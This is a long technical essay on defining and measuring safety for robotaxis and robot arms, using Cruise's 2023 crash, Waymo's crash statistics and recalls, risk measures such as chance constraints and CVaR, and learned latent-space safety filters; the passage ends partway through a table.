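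The crash also showed that a judgment of the robotaxi's behavior can depend on where the recording ends. A video that stops 1.8 seconds after the impact shows the robotaxi braking hard and standing still, but not the dragging that followed. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage Cruise showed the department the day after the crash ended at that stop. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video at its meetings with officials, with internet trouble at several of them, but had not pointed out the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit because the company had withheld the information and because pulling over had raised the risk of further injury. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits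 To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

### Why a stop at the kerb is not safe by definition

Cruise had designed the manoeuvre to bring the car to a minimal risk condition away from traffic. According to the company's report to the federal regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), a post-collision manoeuvre was meant to reduce both safety risks and "other disruption". Koopman points out that the term "minimal risk condition" sounds stronger than its definition. The standard that defines it requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, even if the remaining risk is not the smallest possible.

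A definition of this kind describes the car but not the people around it. The robotaxi was stationary after 1.78 seconds and again after 8.8 seconds. At the first stop a woman was lying under it, and by the second it had dragged her 20 feet and a tyre was resting on her leg. A car parked at the same kerb with nobody near it would have had the same position and speed.

The definition also covers only the end of the run. "Eventually stop at the kerb" is a liveness property, and on its own it permits anything before the stop. It also needs a safety property, in this case the constraint missing from the hazard analysis that the car must not move after a collision until the person has been located. This constraint has the same form as the rule about waiting at the crossing, so a memory variable can express it. Let $c$ become 1 when the car detects an impact with anything other than a vehicle,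 and return to 0 only when the car or a human has located whoever it may have hit. The failure set is then every state in which $c = 1$ and the car is moving.

This rule would have been easier to follow than the one Cruise used. The software had detected an impact, and Cruise's design already treated every struck object that was not a vehicle as a possible person, which was enough to set $c$ to 1 whether the impact was frontal or from the side. Zheng and colleagues warn that any method that switches its response according to an inferred mode is only as reliable as the inference. Cruise's response depended on telling a frontal impact from a side impact in a fraction of a second, and on the map being correct.

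Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and updated the part that detects collisions. The company reported that, with the update, the car would have stayed still on 2 October.

A car that stays put can block traffic, and Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for doing so may have encouraged Cruise to have its cars clear the lane quickly. The wait might be a few seconds if remote staff can see that the car has hit a rubbish bin. But if they cannot see under the car, somebody has to go and look, and Cruise's support workers took 10 to 15 minutes to reach the scene. A strict rule to stay put could therefore block a lane for a quarter of an hour after an unexplained bump, far longer than the 30 seconds in the hazard analysis. That still seems a better error than moving a car that may have a person under it.

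The new rule therefore has to rank above the rule about clearing the lane, but it cannot be absolute, because a car stopped on a railway line with a train coming may have to move. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule below all the others always preserves a rulebook's existing decisions. This rule belongs near the top, so the engineers who add it have to recheck every conflict they had already settled among the rules below it.

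## Stating safety as a probability or an accident rate

A car will sometimes break an important rule, however carefully engineers rank its rules, for example when a sensor misjudges a distance or somebody runs out of a gap that looked empty. If engineers assume the worst of every pedestrian, no state is recoverable unless they stop counting some collisions as failures, as passive safety does. Alternatively, they can keep the failure set unchanged and limit the probability that the car enters it.

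### A small chance in every second

A *chance constraint* requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability. If $d_t$ is the true distance to the nearest person at time $t$, and $\delta$ is the chance of failure that the designer accepts, the rule about keeping 1 metre away becomes

$$\Pr(d_t \ge 1)\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

The car has only a measurement of this distance. Suppose the measurement errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 20 cm, and the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of failure. The measurement is more than 3.09 standard deviations too high only 0.1% of the time, so the car meets the constraint if it keeps a measured distance of 1 + 3.09 × 0.2 = 1.62 metres. Engineers call this tightening the constraint. Schoellig and colleagues list it among the ways to get a probabilistic guarantee from a model learned from data.

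A chance of 0.1% sounds small, but here it applies to every second. If the car drives at this limit down a crowded street for ten minutes, and the errors in different seconds are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{600}\ \approx\ 0.45.$$

Failures in different seconds may not be independent. If they all come from one badly aligned sensor, they may occur on the same trips, and the chance of failure over ten minutes could be as low as 0.1%. If no trip has more than one failure, the chances add up to 60%. The same limit per second therefore allows a failure chance of anywhere from 0.1% to 60% per trip, so a specification needs to state which period its probability covers.

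To guarantee at most a 0.1% chance of failure over the whole ten minutes, however the errors in different seconds are related, the designer can divide it by 600, which allows about 1.7 in a million for each second. With normal errors, the car then has to keep a measured distance of 1.93 metres, only 31 cm more than it needs for 0.1% in each second. But the calculation relies on the far end of the bell curve, where engineers have almost no measurements. If the sensor misses a person completely once in 100,000 readings, no extra distance will achieve 1.7 in a million. Schoellig and colleagues warn of a similar problem with one method of learning a machine's motion from data, which gives overconfident probabilities if engineers choose the wrong form of equation.

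A chance constraint also does not account for how bad a failure is. Passing somebody at 99 cm and running them over each count as one breach.

### A thousand scuffs and one grave injury

Designers can take severity into account by giving each kind of failure a cost. They often start from a *Markov decision process*, a model in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, each step has a reward $r$ for progress on the task and a separate cost $c$ for harm. The designer looks for the controller $\pi$ that collects the most reward while the expected total cost stays within a budget $D$:

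$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le D.$$

An expected cost is an average over all possible runs, so many trivial events can count as much as one serious event. Suppose a scuffed bumper has a cost of 1 and a serious injury has a cost of 1,000. Controller A scuffs a bumper on one trip in ten, and controller B seriously injures someone on one trip in 10,000. Both have an expected cost of 0.1 per trip, so both meet a budget of 0.1.

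| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | A scuffed bumper on 1 trip in 10 | A grave injury on 1 trip in 10,000 |
| Chance of any failure on a trip | 10% | 0.01% |
| Expected cost per trip | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of trips | 1 | 10 |
| Average cost of the worst 0.01% of trips | 1 | 1,000 |

A chance constraint that allows any kind of failure on at most 1% of trips gives a worse answer, because it rejects the controller that scuffs bumpers and accepts the one that injures people.

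The last two rows show the *conditional value at risk*, a measure from finance. An analyst ranks all trips by cost and averages only the worst ones. Plain *value at risk* is the cost at which this worst share begins. At the 1% level it is 1 for controller A and 0 for controller B, since 99.99% of B's trips cost nothing, so on its own it conceals the injuries entirely. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2000) that an optimiser can compute the average of the worst share $1-\alpha$ without ranking anything:

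$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_z\Big\{z+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-z,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

For controller B and the worst 1%, the minimum is at $z=0$, where the formula gives 100 × 0.1 = 10. With a limit of 5, A would therefore pass and B would fail.

The designer still must choose the share of trips to average over and the number of scuffs that equal one injury. Giving injuries their own budget in a constrained decision process is often simpler, and it prevents a car from offsetting an injury by scuffing fewer bumpers.

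Rare and grave events are also the hardest to measure. Controller B has a 37% chance of injuring nobody in 10,000 trips, in which case someone who saw only those trips could easily conclude that it was the safer of the two.

### How many miles without a death

A fleet operator faces this problem with road deaths. Suppose that a fleet has fatal crashes at a constant rate of $r$ per mile, independently of one another. The chance that it drives $m$ miles without one is $e^{-rm}$. To show that the true rate is below $r$, the operator needs a clean record so long that a fleet with rate $r$ would achieve it at most 5% of the time:

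$$e^{-rm}\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad m\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 20}{r}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{r}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, estimated about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024, so a fleet would need to drive 250 million miles without a death. The national rate has been falling, and if it reached 1.1, the fleet would need to drive 273 million miles.

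The required distance grows with each death, to 395 million miles after one and about 525 million after two. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, but its record includes fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The national rate is also a poor standard for this fleet, because it includes motorways and country roads as well as city streets.

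A small improvement takes much longer to show than a large one. If a fleet's true death rate were 20% below 1.2 per 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive about 5.6 billion miles for an even chance of showing any improvement with 95% confidence. At 4 million miles a week, that would take 27 years.

Researchers therefore count outcomes that happen more often. The next table uses the human crash rates that Waymo publishes for the cities where its cars drive. For deaths, the table uses the national rate.

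| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.012 | 250 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.23 | 13 million |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 1.68 | 1.8 million |
| Any reported injury | 3.91 | 0.8 million |

An airbag deployment is also harder to miss than a minor injury such as a sore neck, which a driver may not notice or report. Using any of these outcomes to measure safety has a drawback, because it assumes that deaths fall along with them. That assumption is plausible for crashes of the same kind, but less so if a driverless car avoids ordinary collisions and has a few unusual ones that human drivers never have.

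### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

The latest peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues. It covers 56.7 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat and divides crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, which were 96% less frequent than for human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

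Waymo publishes newer results from the same method on a public web page. By the end of March 2026, the fleet had driven 220.6 million miles. The counts below are calculated from the published reductions. The intervals account for chance in Waymo's count but not for uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
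| Serious injury or death | 50 | 3 | 94% | 82% to 99% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 371 | 66 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Any reported injury | 863 | 156 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

In its update covering data through June, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. These figures include crashes that somebody else caused.

Chance alone cannot explain differences this large, so any serious doubt must be about the benchmark. Waymo's researchers built it from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the parts of each city where the robotaxis drive most. For injuries, they also corrected for the crashes that are never reported to the police, which a national estimate puts at 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes falls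 from 863 to 587, and the reduction falls from 82% to a still large 73%.

The count of serious injuries is less certain because it is small. Waymo takes the severity of a crash from police reports, and marks it as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would double the count, though the reduction would still be 88%.

*Do time of day and day of week matter*, a Waymo study, found that human crash rates on city streets are highest at weekends and at night, peaking between midnight and 4 am. Waymo's benchmark uses yearly averages, so if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving at night than people do, the benchmark is too low and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage. If they do a smaller share, the comparison overstates it.

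### Counting the crashes independently

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) built a different benchmark for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Until June 2025, driverless-car companies had to report even tiny bumps to NHTSA, while people report less than half of their crashes to the police. The researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 instead of correcting the human figures. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name on it. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%.

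IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. Their crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

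The San Francisco figure is hard to reconcile with Waymo's, which shows 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two studies count different crashes, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that uneven police reporting may explain the gap. Part of the gap probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues compared the cars with drivers across the whole urban area, whereas Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive and crashes are more common. Waymo's choice seems fairer for judging the car, but it depends on a statistical model, and the simpler method shows a much smaller advantage.

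Accident rates based on insurance claims do not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than drivers overall. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern driver-assistance systems, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

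Teoh and colleagues also point out that the evidence is fragile. Reading every description by hand will not work for a much larger fleet. They could study only Waymo, because it voluntarily publishes the miles it drives and no national rule requires companies to do so. Outsiders cannot calculate a rate for its competitors.

A more basic objection is that human drivers are a low standard, or "way too low", as a Streetsblog headline put it. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on roads as they are now, and that nobody has reliable figures for the miles that sober, attentive people drive. That is a good answer for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but it is less useful to an engineer who wants to know whether a particular crash was avoidable.

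### Seven cars between the cones

In July 2026, Waymo recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles because they might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists thirteen cases. On 11 April, one car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced measures to handle closures better. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes.

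The filing gives two possible causes. A car might not recognise the construction zone, or it might put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards. The second is a kind of ranking error that a rulebook can contain, and every car with the same software will repeat it in the same circumstances. The new software ranks construction zones higher and slows the car when it may be in one.

A ranking error also caused the school-bus failures. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others would do. Some cars that had stopped for a bus with flashing red lights then wrongly calculated that they were blocking it, so they drove on while its stop arm was still out. Waymo identified the cause in October, updated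 the cars between 5 and 17 November, and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The Austin school district counted more cases than that. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email of 24 November, NHTSA official Topka (2025) cited the district's list of 19 and asked whether Waymo would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. Waymo refused, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

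The violations continued after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one on 12 January. The robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then prompted a remote worker to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This violation had a different cause from the failures in the recall, but a child stepping off the bus would have faced the same danger. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another case on 25 March.

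### Why the average did not show it

Up to March 2026, Waymo's cars in Austin had 0.70 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.35 for human drivers. Over 15.8 million miles, that is about 11 crashes, compared with about 53 at the human rate.

Both records can be accurate because passing a bus seldom injures anybody. If one in every thousand such passes harmed a child, nineteen passes would add 0.019 expected injuries to a total of 11, a difference too small for any analysis of injury rates to detect. Nineteen passes without a collision, which Waymo stresses, are also weak evidence of safety. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, they rule out only a risk above about 15% per pass, which is thousands of times higher than a parent would want.

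Waymo also told reporters that its system "safely navigates thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Carrier Management, 2026). An outsider would need a count of encounters like this to calculate a failure rate, but the encounters and failures would have to come from the same place. Waymo's figure covers the whole country, whereas the nineteen failures come from one school district that has cameras on its buses.

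An average over past miles may also describe software that the cars no longer run. The rule of three assumes a constant rate, but the recall filing traces the bus failures to a single release, so miles driven before August 2025 could not have revealed the fault. The published crash comparison could not have revealed the construction-zone fault either, because it covers surface streets and the cars were on freeways.

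Averages can also hide large differences between types of crash. By March 2026, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes made up 47% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 16% of those expected from the benchmark. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for this reason, although one type's share can grow simply because the others have fallen faster.

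### Whether a good average excuses a bad habit

Many companies judge a driverless car by whether it has a *positive risk balance*, meaning that it causes less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. Waymo's record on city streets meets this standard comfortably. Koopman and Widen object to using positive risk balance as the only standard, and note that it comes from a German government report that also proposed other ethical limits.

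Fewer collisions at intersections mostly benefit adults in cars, while the risk beside a stopped bus falls on children, who have no say in the exchange. Traffic law doesn't let drivers offset risks this way either. A driver who passes a stopped school bus gets a ticket even after thirty years without a crash, because children can rely on the stop arm only if everyone obeys it.

It also matters whether the benefit depends on the harm. A vaccine that saves many people may cause a rare reaction that nobody knows how to prevent. Driving past a school bus's stop arm, by contrast, does not help a Waymo car avoid collisions at intersections. The company can repair the fault and keep the whole benefit, so comparing the present car with a human driver omits the best option, a repaired car.

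According to Koopman and Widen, NHTSA already looks for a defect that it can link to a pattern of losses, and has not historically considered a vehicle's net balance of risk. In the agency's school-bus inquiry, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) concerns the system's ability to follow the law around buses. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA is also planning tests of specific driving behaviour.

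### The reply that lives saved are what counts

Defenders of robotaxis answer that avoiding a serious injury benefits a person just as much, however the car behaves near buses. Waymo estimates that its cars, driving 4 million miles a week, prevent one serious-injury crash about every eight days, and it cites doctors who regard such a record as a public-health breakthrough. If a regulator took the whole fleet off the road for a month to fix one fault, about four more serious-injury crashes would happen, assuming that average human drivers replaced every mile. The true number would probably be lower, because the cars drive some of those miles empty between passengers, and nobody would replace those trips.

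Human drivers also pass school buses. In the January case, five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the robotaxi. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people do this before deciding on the recall. If the drivers who replaced the robotaxis passed buses more often, removing the robotaxis would put more children at risk. Koopman doubts that Waymo's cars were better than people at this, and by his count two of the company's fixes had failed.

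Lives saved are a strong argument against grounding the fleet, but the Austin school district asked only for a pause during pick-up and drop-off. About 7% of Waymo's miles have been in Austin, which would be roughly 290,000 of its 4 million miles a week. If a tenth of those fall in the pick-up and drop-off periods, the request affected 29,000 miles a week. Human drivers in Austin have 0.17 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so if they drove all of those miles instead, there would be about one extra serious-injury crash in 200 school weeks, or more than five school years. Anyone who counts only lives and injuries would have to weigh that against the risk to children from the passes that the pause would have prevented, and nobody has measured that risk.

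Waymo accepted a larger pause when the fault was on freeways. After the seven cars drove between the cones, it restricted freeway driving on 19 May and began to resume it on 25 June. Its cars kept carrying passengers on city streets during that time.

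## Learning what counts as failure from examples

An operator can count injuries or illegal passes of school buses because police reports, cameras and traffic law establish what counts as one. Other failures are easy to see but lack such a definition. If a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets by its closed end, the sweets spill out, and anyone watching can see that it has failed, but an engineer would struggle to write this failure as an inequality. The engineer can't tell where the sweets are from the arm's joint angles, and even with the position of every sweet, would need equations for how a soft bag folds and slides. Instead, the engineer can collect pictures of spilled and unspilled bags and have a computer learn to tell them apart.

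### From robot video to a failure set

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a *latent safety filter* built this way. The filter does the same job as the safety filters for cars, but works from camera images.

They began with a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change when the robot acts. Its encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers called the *latent state*, $z$. Another part predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. For the bag, they trained the model on 1,300 recordings. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, lifted the bag without a spill in 150, and spilled sweets in the other 150.

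They then labelled the images by hand, according to whether a failure was visible, and trained a classifier $\ell(z)$ that should be positive for safe images and negative for failures. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}}\max\{0,\ \delta-\ell(z)\}\;+\;\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{fail}}\max\{0,\ \delta+\ell(z)\}.$$

With $\delta = 1$, a safe image that scores 0.4 incurs a penalty of 0.6, and a spill image that scores 0.4 incurs 1.4. Safe images that score at least 1 and spill images that score at most −1 incur no penalty. The formula averages the two groups separately, so a few hundred spill images count as much in total as many thousands of safe images. The learned failure set contains every latent state with a negative score.

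This score is the margin that the reachability recursion needs. The researchers solved the recursion inside the world model, so the trial and error took place in predicted scenes and caused no further real spills. A latent state can have hundreds of numbers, too many for a grid, so they approximated the values with reinforcement learning. When the robot is working, the filter checks the value of each action's predicted result. If the value is too low, the filter replaces the action with the one that has the highest value.

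### A car, a cluttered table and a bag of sweets

The first test was a problem with a known answer. A simulated car drives at a constant speed and has to steer around a round obstacle. Its true state has only three variables, so a computer can work out exactly which states are recoverable. Nakamura and colleagues gave their filter only images and the car's heading, from 2,000 random drives. Of all states, it correctly classified 75.9% as safe and 21.7% as unsafe. It classified 0.3% as safe when they were doomed, and 2.1% as unsafe when they were recoverable. The F1 score combines both kinds of error:

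$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.759}{2\times 0.759+0.003+0.021}=0.984.$$

A filter that learned from the car's true position and equations of motion scored 0.987, so working from images cost very little here.

The 0.984 measures agreement with the exact solution, not how often the car stays safe. Correct "safe" verdicts also raise the score, and most states are safe. When the score is calculated for finding doomed states instead, the same four numbers give 0.948. When the filter steered the car from 250 recoverable starting states, it avoided the obstacle in 240 cases, compared with 246 for the filter that knew the true state.

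In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could push and tilt the red blocks but failed if either fell over. In one run, the classifier reported a failure only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen. The recursion had already classified failure as unavoidable at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 starting positions, the arm's own controller knocked a block over in 36% of runs, although its training had penalised this. With the filter, it did so in 20% and succeeded in all the others. A rival filter, which blocks any action whose estimated risk exceeds a limit, was hard to tune. The arm failed in 28% of runs with the limit at 0.1. Lowering the limit to 0.05 reduced failures only to 22%, and in another 70% of runs the arm never finished.

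The 63.6% fall in violations comes from tests in which a real robot arm lifted the bag under a deliberately poor controller. The researchers had trained this controller on demonstrations with the bag sealed from the inside, so it had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. The filter reduced the number of runs with spilled sweets from 11 of 15 to 4 of 15, a drop of 7 out of 11. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but with only 15 runs each, its size is uncertain. The filter also made the spills smaller. Three of the four lost a single sweet and the fourth lost 24% of the bag, whereas the controller alone often lost about 85%. The filter did not hinder a good controller, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without it.

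### What the world model has never seen

Nakamura and colleagues write that even a perfect solution of the recursion would assure only that the robot does all it can to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". They saw the effect of this limit when they tested a filter trained on red Skittles bags. It also prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags and on a black tablecloth, but it failed with M&M's bags, which are stiffer. They suspect that the encoder recognised the M&M's bags as similar, but that the world model could not predict how they would move.

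Missing training data can make a filter classify unsafe states as safe. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car that has to avoid two regions, one of which never appears in its training drives. When the world model predicted a drive into that region, the car in the prediction suddenly jumped to a safe place. Suppose the car's current margin is 0.4 and every action really leads to a crash with a margin of −1, so the true value of the state is −1. The recursion always takes the best available action, so if the model wrongly predicts that just one action makes the car jump to a state worth 0.5, the recursion gives min{0.4, 0.5} = 0.4 and the state counts as safe.

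Gaps in the data can also make a filter too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the car's world model without any right turns, the filter classified states as doomed if only a right turn could have saved the car.

More recordings do not help if the sensors cannot detect the danger. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested whether a robot arm holding a pan of wax on a hotplate would lift it before the wax overheated. A filter with an ordinary camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also had an infrared camera lifted it every time. In a simulated version of the problem, a vehicle crosses a hot zone and looks burnt only after it leaves. The camera-only filter learned to keep the vehicle in the hot zone, where it overheated without visible signs of failure.

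### Counting unfamiliar states as failures

One response is to forbid anything the robot has not seen before, which the NSF workshop's participants listed as "absence of outliers". Seo and colleagues did this with a filter called UNISafe. They trained several networks on the same recordings to predict the next latent state. The networks tend to agree where they have plenty of data and to disagree elsewhere, so their disagreement $u$ serves as a measure of novelty. UNISafe replaces the margin with

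$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling constant. The result is negative if the state looks like a known failure or if the disagreement exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$. The recursion then steers the robot away from unfamiliar states as it does from spills, while it still has a way out.

Nobody has labelled examples of everything a robot has not seen, so the researchers set the threshold $\epsilon$ using familiar recordings held out of training, so that nearly all of them stay almost entirely below it. This limits false alarms on familiar scenes, but not how often the filter misses a new danger. In a simulation where the car had never seen a failure, the filter built with this threshold caught 95% of the doomed states. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut this to 43%.

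The main experiment used a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives the results over 1,000 starting positions.

| | Failed | Succeeded | Did not finish | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Filter for known failures | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 37.7% |

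For every 1,000 attempts, counting novelty as failure prevented about 100 more failures but left about 70 more attempts unfinished. This trade-off is good if a failure breaks something and an unfinished attempt only wastes time. The trade-off was worse with a cruder measure of novelty that did not separate unfamiliarity from ordinary randomness, since failures fell only to 18% and 28% of attempts did not finish.

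Unfamiliar situations are often harmless. The green Skittles bag was new to the robot but behaved just like the red one, so a filter that treated every new colour as a failure would have blocked a safe lift. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, found a similar problem when they disturbed the world model of a simulated arm that had to carry a globe past a vase. UNISafe had the fewest failures of the filters they compared, but it repeatedly classified the arm's situation as unfamiliar and often stalled.

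Cao and Bansal also found a danger that UNISafe failed to detect. Their simulated car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' predictions were all wrong but still similar to one another, so the novelty score stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter compares each predicted latent state with the one then computed from the camera images. As the error grows, the filter considers a wider range of possible next states and acts on the worst of them. In the slippery area, it steered the car away in time. On a real arm with delayed camera images, it rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best competing method. But it can react only after the model has made a mistake, which may be too late for a sudden failure.

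### Changing the failure set with a picture

All these filters use a fixed definition of failure, and engineers have to compute new values whenever they add another kind of failure. This doesn't suit a robot that sweeps chocolates across a table if its user wants one corner kept clear today and filled tomorrow. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the failure at run time with an image, such as one of chocolates lying in the forbidden corner.

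The filter compares the current scene with the picture. Raw latent states are a poor basis for this, because two images can resemble each other in ways that have nothing to do with the failure. The researchers therefore trained an extra network, the projector $P$, to make similarity reflect how close the objects are to each other's positions in the two images. They measure it by the cosine of the angle between the projected states, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For a picture with latent state $z_c$, the failure set is

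$$\mathcal F_c=\{z:\ \operatorname{sim}(P(z),P(z_c))\ \ge\ s\}.$$

While solving the recursion, the researchers used randomly chosen images from the recordings as the forbidden picture. The filter therefore learns values for many possible failures and needs no retraining when the user supplies a new forbidden picture.

The threshold $s$ sets how similar two images must be to count as the same failure. The researchers choose it by *conformal prediction*, which calibrates a threshold on labelled examples. Suppose they have 99 pairs of images that count as the same failure, and want the filter to recognise at least 90% of such pairs. They rank the pairs from most to least similar and set $s$ to the similarity of the 90th, say 0.7. If a new pair comes from the same source as the 99, it has at least a 90% chance of scoring 0.7 or more. To recognise 99%, they would use the 99th pair, which might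 score only 0.5. The failure set would then be larger, and the robot would stop sooner.

In a simulation, Agrawal and colleagues labelled two images as the same failure if the car's positions in them were within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 metres of each other. The car's closest approach to the forbidden place averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres with the three resulting thresholds, so the labels controlled the size of the failure set as intended.

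AnySafe had an F1 score of 0.971 over 50 different pictures, close to the 0.980 of a filter trained for one fixed obstacle. But it classified 8.2% of doomed states as safe, twice the fixed filter's 4.1%. On the real table, the researchers replayed 30 sweeps towards forbidden places, and AnySafe kept the objects far enough away more than 98% of the time. It also recognised a forbidden place that lay between the regions covered by three fixed filters, all of which missed it.

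The calibration guarantee applies only to the similarity measure. Agrawal and colleagues use the same threshold for the values from the recursion, assuming the errors in those values are small. They limit the method to pictures like those in the training recordings. The projector learned from labels about position, so if the method were given a photograph of a broken cup, it would probably treat any cup in that place as a failure, rather than any broken cup.

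### Learned and written limits compared

| | Hand-written limit | Learned failure set | AnySafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | None | Images of safe scenes and failures, including 150 recorded spills for the bag | 300 labelled recordings and 4,000 calibration images for the table, then one picture per failure |
| Coverage | Whatever engineers can measure and write down | Failures that the sensors can detect and the recordings include | Failures that resemble an image in the recordings |
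| Proof | Can cover every run the model allows | At best, a limit on the share of errors in cases like the calibration examples | A limit on errors in the similarity measure |
| Audit | Read the formula | Test many cases | Test many cases for many pictures |

The difference in what can be proved is hard to remove. *Science of Safe AI* notes that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because such properties typically have no formula. In their overview of learning methods, Schoellig and colleagues list safety filters among the components that can make a controller safe when it learns from a model. When failure is learned from examples, the filter also learns from a model, so its errors need a separate check.

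Learned sets also depend on hand-written thresholds, which are easy to overlook because they are in the labelling rules. In the simulation with the red blocks, a block counted as fallen once it leaned to within 1 radian, or 57 degrees, of the table. In a second task, an arm tilted an opaque bottle of rice, and Kim and colleagues counted a spill only if more than five grains came out. An auditor can read and dispute these rules, but cannot read the boundary that a network has learned from the labels.

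It therefore makes sense for engineers to write down every limit they can express and have the system learn only the rest. The arm with the bag can keep its numerical limits on speed and force, so that nobody has to collect examples of injuries to teach it those limits.

### How an evaluator would find a wrong boundary

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that a safety claim can be falsified but never absolutely proven, and that a component's score means little without knowing how the component will be used. An evaluator should therefore look for cases that the filter gets wrong. The most informative cases are pairs of scenes that differ in a single dangerous detail.

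Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, made 600 pairs of scenes in which a ball rolls through a maze containing a block that only the camera can detect. The ball and the proposed action are the same in both scenes of a pair, but the block is in a different place, so the action is safe in one scene and causes a collision in the other. The researchers compared three filters, all calibrated to accept about 2% of hazardous actions.

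| What the filter learned from | Pairs told apart | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
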